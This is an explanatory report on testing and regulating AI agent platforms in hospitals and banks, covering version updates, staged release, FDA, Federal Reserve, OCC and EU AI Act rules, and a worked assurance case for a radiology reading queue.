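*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammography examinations. AUC rose from 0.908 with version 1.7, which was used in the MASAI trial, to 0.928 with version 2.1. The number of cancers given the highest score, 10, rose from 732 to 778 out of 937.

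That net gain of 46 is the difference between 81 cancers that gained the top score and 35 that lost it. In a workflow like MASAI's, where only examinations that score 10 get two readers, those 35 would lose their second reader. The new version also gave a score of 10 to 31.4% of the examinations that had led radiologists to recall a healthy woman, up from 25.2%. A screening programme would need to check its threshold and workload before switching, even though the new version is better on average.

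Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy and still break individual cases, and that no single signal predicts which ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that grade search results. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke only 2.3% of cases with one prompt, but with another prompt the rate was much higher for nearly all the model families tested.

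### Why a new orchestrator can break an unchanged system

Replacing the orchestrator can change how the platform uses every specialised model on it. Suppose a trader asks the fund's agent to size a position "for this week". The old orchestrator requested a one-day volatility forecast, received 1% and bought $10 million of shares. The new one requests a five-day forecast and receives about 2.2%, which is equally correct. If it puts that figure into the daily sizing rule, the fund buys only about $4.5 million, even though the forecaster and the rule haven't changed. The new orchestrator's reading of the request may even be more sensible than the old one's.

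At the hospital, a new orchestrator that reads images better might stop calling the pneumothorax classifier and answer by itself, which would replace a validated model with an untested one.

Small changes in format can also cause failures. In a small manual study of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrapped its output in extra data and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Code that expects a particular field may then stop or read the wrong value. A database function written by one model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change by the supplier may have been the cause, but language models also vary between runs, so a single failure can't confirm this.

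### Pinning, regression tests and staged release

Version pinning means specifying an exact model version instead of accepting whatever the supplier currently offers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where suppliers allow it. The platform's operator should also pin the prompts, tool descriptions and data-preparation code, because a change in any of them can alter a call. Pinning a rented model only postpones a change of version, since the supplier can withdraw the old one.

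*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that logs the model version with every input and output. A model can reach the clinical display only if it has a label with its intended use, its performance by subgroup and the date of its last revalidation.

A fixed regression test runs the same stored cases before and after a change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends repeating it whenever the language model, the prompts or the document collection changes significantly. An output fails if it breaks a requirement, but not if it only differs harmlessly in wording. The fund could store 300 requests with the correct share, horizon, unit and position for each.

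One failed case doesn't prove that the new version is worse, because the old one might also fail it on another run. *CASPER* (2026) therefore looks at groups of similar cases. If the system used to handle 38 of 40 requests about children's films correctly and now handles 29, something has probably broken. Nine extra failures scattered across many kinds of request would be harder to interpret.

In a staged release, the new version first runs silently, then handles a small share of the work, and finally takes over. Mayo first checks the routing and computing capacity, then has volunteer radiologists try the algorithm in their normal work, and usually releases it at one site before others. A fund could have the new version trade with simulated money first and then allow it small positions.

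Sending a small share of requests to the new version first limits harm better than it detects rare faults. If the new version handles 5% of 10,000 requests and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing that error at this stage is only 39%. Going back to the old version has risks too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that, after a successful upgrade, reverting can break many more cases than the upgrade did.

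### Changes authorised in advance

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer specify future changes in its original submission and make them later without another one. Congress authorised these plans in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them.

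The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. A plan can cover both manual changes and those the software makes automatically.

The manufacturer of the pneumothorax classifier might plan to retrain it each year on films from new portable machines. The protocol could require at least 90% sensitivity on films from hospitals that supplied no training data, both overall and for portable machines alone. If the retrained model reached only 88% on either measure, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also couldn't use this plan to extend the classifier to children.

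The FDA says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded under US law, and a significant change outside the plan would probably need a new submission. The FDA also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and what has changed under it.

Such a plan suits a manufacturer that controls its own model. Writing one is much harder for an orchestrator whose supplier decides when to change it and may not say what will change. The manufacturer could still promise to pin the orchestrator's version and accept a new one only after it passes fixed tests, if the FDA agreed that this was specific enough.

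### Labels shaped by the model

Hospitals often use radiologists' reports to check or retrain a model. If the radiologists saw the model's output first, their reports are not an independent reference. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and the model finds 80. The table shows the sensitivity the hospital would measure if radiologists confirmed all 80 and caught some of the other 20.

| Cases radiologists catch among the model's 20 misses | Cases in the reports | Measured sensitivity |
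|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 10 | 90 | 89% |
| 0 | 80 | 100% |

When a model is scored against radiologists' reports, it appears to perform better the more the radiologists rely on it, because their reports are more likely to repeat its errors. Retraining on these reports would also teach the next version that films with missed abnormalities were normal.

Corrected outlines can have a similar weakness. At Mayo, specialists correct some algorithms' outlines, and the team studies the final versions to find failures. The corrections are good evidence of large errors, but a specialist who starts from the algorithm's outline may leave small ones in place. To limit this effect, a hospital can have radiologists read a random sample before they see the model's answer and, where possible, use later scans or treatment as the reference.

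### Forecasts that move prices

Trading on a return forecast tends to make it less useful, because traders buy ahead of a predicted rise. The model's live results then fall short of its backtest, which uses historical data from when nobody was trading on its forecasts.

A volatility forecast can instead help to make itself true. When the forecast rises from 1% to 1.25%, the fund's sizing rule cuts its position from $10 million to $8 million. If many funds sell at once, the price may fall sharply, which raises measured volatility and the next forecast. Let g be the further rise in the forecast that results from each unit of the previous rise. If g is below 1, the total rise is

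initial rise × (1 + g + g² + …) = initial rise / (1 − g).

For one small fund, g might be 0.005, so the effect is negligible. If 100 such funds followed the same forecast and their effects added up, g would be 0.5 and the rise would double. These values are illustrative, but they show why no fund could find the problem by testing the model on its own trades.

### Many firms using the same model

Shared reliance also means shared errors. The formula for the typical error of two averaged forecasts extends to N forecasts:

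s × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N].

If 100 funds each had a typical forecast error of 20% and their errors were independent, the errors would nearly cancel, leaving an error of about 2% in their average forecast. That error would be about 14% if the funds' errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 20% if every fund used the same model. With a shared model, the funds would take too much risk on the same days and might all try to reduce it at the same time.

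The Federal Reserve's guidance describes a version of this risk but does not estimate its size. It advises banks to consider their models together as well as separately, because common assumptions, data or methods could make several fail at once. It concerns the models within each bank, so a bank could follow it without learning that its competitors use the same forecaster. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover hedge funds.

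In Brini's test, the volatility models' forecasts were too low on average, so funds that used different models could still have made the same mistake. Whether one popular model could set off a wave of selling depends on how many firms trade on these models, how similar their trades are, and how far those trades move prices. The test doesn't show any of these.

Firms can also use the same model and make different trades. If the volatility forecast rises from 5% to 7%, the fund that caps its position at $125 million sells nothing, because the cap applies at both forecasts. Without the cap, it would sell about $57 million.

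Supervisors could begin to measure the risk by comparing the lists of models that banks commonly keep, which would show how many banks rely on the same supplier or public model. They would also need data on the banks' positions, because a bank that uses a forecast only in its risk report adds nothing to the selling.

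## What regulators evaluate and who must supply the evidence

A list of a bank's models helps a supervisor only if it includes whatever could cause a loss. A list of forecasting models would not have revealed the sixteenfold trading error, because the orchestrator caused it. Every regulator has to define what it evaluates, which may be a model, a finished product or a particular use, and that definition largely determines who has to supply evidence.

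### Which software is a medical device

The FDA regulates medical software only if it is a medical device. Since 2016, American law has not counted software that supports clinicians' decisions as a device if it meets four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as guidelines and patients' records, it must offer its support to health professionals, and it must let them review the reasons for a recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

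The FDA issued new guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. It describes which functions may fall outside the definition of a device and when the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements, known as enforcement discretion. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that one new feature or marketing claim can change the regulatory analysis even if the technology stays the same.

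The pneumothorax classifier fails the first condition, so the exemption can't cover it, however well it explains its answers. The orchestrator might qualify if it reads only text and suggests an order for the films, which a radiologist can check and approve. If it analyses the images or reorders the queue by itself, it almost certainly doesn't qualify. An upgrade that lets the orchestrator read images could turn exempt software into a device.

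The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) covers products that combine a device function with other functions. Even if an orchestrator is exempt, the law lets the FDA assess how it affects the safety and effectiveness of the device function. If one company sold the classifier and the orchestrator as a single product, the FDA could ask whether the orchestrator sends the classifier the wrong films. If a hospital buys them from two companies and connects them itself, there may be no company responsible for the combination.

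### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and asked for comments by 19 October. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The paper could apply to a device in which a language model calls an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't apply to the classifier on its own.

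Generative devices accept open-ended requests and can answer the same request differently each time, so nobody can test every input. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that hallucinations can look entirely credible and that the limits of a device's intended use can be unclear.

The FDA suggests classifying each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Many of the examples here come from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions to the FDA. A heart disease risk score is non-directive information, while firmly telling someone to seek emergency care directs an action. Actions under a clinician's supervision are more independent than either, and fully autonomous actions are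 the most independent. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because an error in the stroke treatment could do far more harm.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. The law firm WSGR points out that a measurement can also carry significant risk without directing anyone, if users can't tell whether it is correct. That would apply to an agent that reports a tumour's volume to a doctor who sees only the summary.

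The axes apply to functions, so one agent can occupy several positions. An agent supplies information when it answers a radiologist's question about a guideline and acts under supervision when it moves a film in the queue. Conversations can also drift from information to instructions. A developer would have to assess every function the orchestrator could realistically perform, and the number of functions grows with each new tool.

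*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the usual method for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On this view, less supervision makes harm from a wrong output more likely. But supervision reduces that probability only if the supervisor catches errors. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists adopted the AI's wrong answer in at least 31% of the cases they had got right alone, so added supervision could lower a device's risk rating without making it much safer.

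The scheme also has gaps that matter for product planning. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the scheme doesn't help developers decide whether a function is a device. The FDA also doesn't specify what evidence it would expect for each combination of independence and harm, or how the combinations relate to its three existing device classes.

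### Testing the finished device

The FDA wants to evaluate "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model alone. According to WSGR, results for the foundation model are unlikely to be enough because prompts, document retrieval, safety filters, workflow and the user interface can all change how the device performs. A benchmark score for MedGemma would therefore not show that a product using it is competent. In the imaging studies, too, the same language model and tools gave different results when arranged differently.

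The proposed approach resembles the assessment of doctors, who pass examinations and then practise under supervision. The first stage, benchmarking, tests the device outside the clinic on ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the tests examine | A possible test for an imaging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (three elements) | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | A request to read a child's film with an adult model |
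| Clinical proficiency (four) | Knowledge, gathering information, measurement, communication | A tumour diameter in centimetres where the form requires millimetres |
| Generalisability (two) | Repeated runs and rewording, results by patient group | The same request in five different wordings |
| Agentic competence (one) | Safe planning, recognising tool errors, asking a person before irreversible actions | A classifier that returns another patient's result |

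The elements and their contents come from Innolitics, and the last column adds examples. The last group would apply only to agents. Its single element covers most of the errors in the 2026 imaging studies, such as choosing the wrong outlining model or measuring the wrong part of a scan.

There are no pass criteria yet for medical AI agents. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of actions should affect the criteria. Some agents, such as those that only draft documents, may fall outside the FDA's authority. An agent that controlled another medical device, for instance, would raise further questions.

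Developers would set the test methods, scoring and pass marks in advance. People grading the answers would have to be independent of both the device's developer and the foundation model's developer, and the FDA would expect the same of a language model used as a grader. GPT-4o, for example, would not qualify to grade an agent that runs on GPT-4o. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks can be unrepresentative or too easy, or can end up in a model's training data.

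The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks the device in real or realistic use. The FDA lists five approaches in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on real patients' past data
- shadow deployment, which is another name for silent running
- consultations with actors who play patients
- clinicians' judgements of the device's answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial

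The right type of study depends on what the developer claims, and the FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. Shadow deployment could show that an agent would have prioritised the right films, but it couldn't have produced the LungIMPACT trial's main finding, that faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis. A developer that claims a benefit to patients would need a prospective study.

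WSGR reports two further questions that bear on agents: whether to evaluate the clinician and the device as a team, and whether to compare the device with the care that patients would otherwise receive. For overnight X-rays, that care might be a queue in order of arrival, which would be a much easier standard to beat than an immediate reading by a specialist.

Lenz regards the two stages as new names for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA doesn't discuss how a developer should set the design requirements that determine the pass marks. Setting them is especially hard for a general agent, because "help with radiology" gives a tester nothing to measure against, whereas the hospital can say what the queue has to achieve.

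### Less testing before release and more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if the developer monitors the device more closely afterwards. For this monitoring, it mentions repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift.

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is true, and it matters for a device whose language model may change several times a year. But Innolitics is a consultancy that sells services to companies that would save money under this arrangement, and it doesn't address the patients who would be harmed before monitoring detects a failure.

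Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of outputs. Each serious failure then has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so on average about 100 failures will have happened by the time the reviewers see the first. This average is the same however rare the failures are, but rarer failures take longer to reach it. Reviewing 10% of outputs reduces it to about 10. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures they see, both averages double.

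The exchange is therefore suitable when errors are mild or easy to reverse, such as a clumsy summary that a radiologist will correct, but not when an agent starts stroke treatment. Software could check every output instead of a sample, but the FDA acknowledges that someone would also have to evaluate that software.

Lenz doubts the FDA will go far in this direction. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring ideas. Predetermined change control plans could cover some updates, but many changes to a generative system are hard to specify in advance.

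### A confidential file on the foundation model

A company that builds a device on someone else's language model may know little about how the supplier trained the model or when the supplier will change it. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily submit a master file, a set of confidential documents held by the agency. With the supplier's permission, a device developer could then refer to the file in its own submission.

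According to Hall Render, the file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results by patient group and the supplier's commitments about updates. It would save each developer from reproducing the same information. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device developer would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

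The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, suppliers have what the FDA calls "limited incentive to disclose", since most of their revenue comes from elsewhere. Second, the file is confidential, so device developers can cite it but not necessarily read it. An FDA reviewer might read that a model often confuses left and right in X-rays, while the developer doesn't know to test for this. The hospital would know even less. A file would be more useful if suppliers had to share known failures with the developers who rely on it.

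More than 500 comments offered competing views on the best approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). On 1 October, the FDA listed draft guidance on generative AI among its priorities for the following 12 months, along with final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version of the generative AI guidance would come later, even if the draft appears on time.

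In the meantime, individual decisions may set the direction. Covington points out that the FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. Innolitics cites a more recent precedent, the FDA's December 2025 clearance of a narrow language-model function from the company UpDoc. The function works under a clinician's supervision. It converses with the user but internally follows a deterministic protocol, much like the fixed workflows that need the least new evidence.

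### What American bank guidance counts as a model

The main American guidance for banks, SR 26-2, is organised around models rather than products. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on such theories.

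A model's materiality should determine how much scrutiny it gets. Materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose. A volatility forecast has little materiality in an internal research note, but if it sets positions in a $5 billion trading book, it is highly material and the bank should validate it more rigorously. The agencies advise banks to watch for conditions that could make an immaterial model material. On an agent platform, a single tool call could create those conditions, so the bank should check the call logs as well as its list of models.

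Validation has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. Nobody can derive a foundation model's forecast from economic theory, but the guidance also accepts comparisons with other models, such as Log-HAR.
- Outcomes analysis includes backtests.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as markets, products and customers change.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank needs the model sooner, the agencies suggest telling users about its limits and restricting its use. The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

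The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers. A bank should understand such a model's design, development data and performance even if the supplier keeps the code secret. For a time-series foundation model, this includes the dates of the pretraining data, which the bank needs to rule out look-ahead bias. The advice to consider models together also applies when one model's output is another's input.

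This guidance is not binding. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank into unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so banks must decide for themselves how to govern them.

### A forecasting model called by an agent

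Suppose a bank's agent asks a time-series foundation model for a volatility forecast and uses it to size a trade. The forecaster uses statistical methods to produce a quantitative estimate, so it seems to meet the definition of a model. But some of these forecasters are generative in a technical sense. The original version of Amazon's Chronos converts past values into tokens and samples its forecast one token at a time, as a language model does. Later versions return a range directly.

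The sensible reading of SR 26-2 is that the first version and the later ones are all models, because they all produce numbers that the bank can backtest. The guidance excludes generative AI for reasons that have more to do with open-ended systems than with numerical forecasts. It doesn't define generative AI, so a bank could argue that it covers only the later versions, but the missing definition is a poor reason to treat the versions differently.

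The guidance excludes the orchestrator because it is agentic and the sizing rule because it is simple arithmetic. The sixteenfold error happened between these two components, so a bank could validate its forecaster exactly as the guidance recommends and still have no evidence about the step that went wrong.

The guidance partly covers this kind of error. It warns that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it, and that using a model beyond its original purpose calls for further analysis. An examiner could therefore treat the misread forecast as misuse of a validated model. But this approach depends on a forecasting model being involved. If the bank's agent misread a news article instead, there would be no model that the examiner could say was misused.

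In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would issue a request for information to banks and the public about generative and agentic AI "in the near future". The agencies were still planning the request in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there was no public sign of it by the end of November.

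### The OCC's framework and British rules

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and was one of the three agencies behind SR 26-2. On 4 November 2026 it went further than SR 26-2 by publishing its own framework for examiners who assess banks' generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order issued a month earlier.

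Under the framework, controls should depend on what an agent is allowed to do and increase with the consequences of failure, whatever the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The sizing rule, which SR 26-2 excludes because it is arithmetic, would therefore come under scrutiny once an agent used it to place orders.

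Examiners may consider how reversible an action is, how much autonomy and access the agent has, whether the bank can trace the agent's outputs, and whether an outside supplier is involved. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk, from tools under full human control to partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on customers or finances. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks would also need a way to suspend an agent and records detailed enough to reconstruct its significant actions.

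Like SR 26-2, the OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator and describes its language as largely permissive. In practice, it will affect banks through the questions examiners ask. Examiners were already asking about agents' limits, approvals, audit trails and shutdown procedures in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

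The Bank of England's 2023 principles for managing model risk, SS1/23, also centre on models, but their definition includes methods whose output is qualitative. The American definition requires quantitative estimates, so an orchestrator that turns a forecast into a written recommendation fits the British one much better. The wider definition brings more under one validation process, but it also requires banks to apply tests designed for forecasts to a system that writes prose.

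### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates AI systems according to their use, and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Among permitted systems, high-risk ones face the strictest requirements. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, log events and design the systems for human oversight.

The Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. This covers most software that helps doctors diagnose patients, including the pneumothorax classifier. In finance, the Act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems that forecast share prices or volatility.

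An agent that mistakenly bought $160 million of shares would therefore not be high-risk under the Act, while one that helped decide a €5,000 personal loan would be. This is because the Act is mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Other EU rules cover algorithmic trading.

The same forecasting model can be high-risk in one use but not in another. Suppose a bank's agent usually forecasts market volatility, and an employee asks it to forecast a loan applicant's income from two years of bank statements. The forecast then contributes to a credit assessment. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The bank could therefore take on those duties through a single request, without buying or building anything new.

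The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply to listed uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Until then, makers of medical AI still have to comply with EU device law.

| Rules | What they evaluate | Do they cover the orchestrator? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | The finished device | Yes, if it is part of a device | None |
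| Federal Reserve guidance, SR 26-2 | A quantitative model and its use | No | Not enforceable |
| OCC framework | An AI system or agent and what it may do | Yes | No new requirements |
| EU AI Act | An AI system and its use | Yes, if it is part of a high-risk system | Binding from the postponed dates |

### Who can supply which evidence

An agent platform usually involves at least four parties. One is the integrator, which connects the models to the platform and may be a software company or the hospital or bank itself.

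| Party | Evidence it can supply | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, accuracy by patient group or market, known limits | How an orchestrator calls the model |
| Platform supplier | Logs, tests of tool choice, notice of updates | Diagnoses, trading results and local rules |
| Integrator | Tests of the whole system, input checks, fault injection | The suppliers' confidential information |
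| Hospital or bank | Local cases, final outcomes, how staff respond | Failures at other customers |

Evidence is often missing because each party expects the next to provide it. Google leaves much of the checking to developers, Microsoft to whoever deploys its model, and Anthropic to users. Each position is reasonable by itself, but the radiologist or trader who uses the system may assume that someone else has already tested the combined system.

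Evidence can also be missing on how components work together. Neither the forecaster's developer nor the platform supplier would normally test whether a particular orchestrator reads that forecaster's units correctly, so that task belongs to the integrator. A hospital that connects tools through the Model Context Protocol is an integrator, even if it has no one who can run the tests.

An increase in rare failures is hard to recognise from one site. Suppose a hospital averages one serious miss every two months, and a software update doubles the rate. The hospital now sees about one a month, but even at the old rate it would see at least one in 39% of months. Ten such hospitals together would see about ten a month instead of five. At the old rate, they would see ten or more in only about 3% of months, so a supplier that collected reports from all ten could detect the change quickly. If the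 hospitals don't report their misses, each holds only its own part of the evidence and nobody has all of it.

When a supplier updates a model, its customers may not know. Hall Render advises companies to cover version control, audit rights, notice of updates and incident response in their contracts. Legal 500 adds that a supplier might withdraw a model or restrict its use in healthcare, so a company needs a fallback. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these contract terms. If the supplier won't promise to announce changes, the hospital could still require approval before an agent acts.

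American rules place ultimate responsibility on the company that brings a device to market and on the bank that uses a model, but they don't give either one access to the evidence. A bank can't examine pretraining data that its supplier won't disclose, so it should limit what the model may do.

### An assurance case for the reading queue

An assurance case is a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. The American documents impose no requirements, so an assurance case is optional under them, but writing one is a good way to identify what evidence is missing.

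In the hospital's overnight queue, the orchestrator reads each request and sends adults' frontal chest films to the pneumothorax classifier. If the score is above the threshold clinicians have agreed, code moves the film to the front. The hospital wants to claim that radiologists will read at least 80% of films showing a pneumothorax within 30 minutes, and that no film will wait more than three hours. The figures below are invented.

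| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 99% of suitable films reach the classifier | No failures in 400 logged requests | Integrator | Future requests are similar |
| 2. The classifier flags at least 88% of pneumothoraces | It flagged 276 of 300 confirmed cases | Model developer and hospital | Patients, scanners and threshold stay the same |
| 3. At least 99% of flagged films move to the front | No failures in 400 flagged films | Integrator | The queue software stays the same |
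| 4. Radiologists read at least 97% of those films within 30 minutes | 5 of 400 were late | Hospital | Night staffing stays the same |
| 5. No film waits more than three hours | Code puts a film next once it has waited two and a half hours; tests on the busiest past nights | Integrator and hospital | A radiologist is always available |

The percentages in the first four claims are cautious lower limits. The classifier flagged 92% of the confirmed cases, for example, but with 300 cases the true figure could be as low as 88%. At worst, the failures at the four steps all affect different patients, so they add up:

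100% − (1% + 12% + 1% + 3%) = 83%.

This is above the 80% the hospital wants to claim. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too optimistic, so the chance that all four hold is at least 90%.

A careful reviewer would still reject the argument, because its first claim is about all suitable films and its conclusion is about patients with a pneumothorax. If 1% of films show a pneumothorax, the 400 logged requests include only about four such patients. The evidence would look the same even if the orchestrator handled ordinary requests perfectly but regularly mishandled the hurried, badly worded ones that doctors write for patients who can't breathe.

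The hospital can fix this by running the 300 confirmed cases through the whole system, starting from the doctor's original request, and counting how many films reach the front. That test would replace the first three claims. It is hard to run because at 1% prevalence the hospital needs about 30,000 films to find 300 cases. A small hospital would have to use cases from elsewhere and justify assuming that its own patients, scanners and doctors' requests are similar.

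The person who writes an assurance case usually wants the system approved, which makes it easy to overlook gaps in the argument. The "effective challenge" that US bank supervisors recommend would help. Someone who didn't build the system should look for flaws in each step of the argument and have the authority to delay the system's release.

The argument also covers only the steps up to when the image is read. Given the LungIMPACT result, the hospital couldn't use this case to claim that patients recover sooner. It would have to measure how quickly patients with a pneumothorax receive treatment.

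Stating the assumptions shows which evidence a change invalidates. A new portable X-ray machine affects the test of the classifier, and a cut in night staff affects the fourth and fifth claims. If the platform supplier replaces the orchestrator, the hospital no longer has evidence that the right films reach the classifier. It should go back to reading films in order of arrival, with doctors marking urgent cases by hand, until it has repeated the test.
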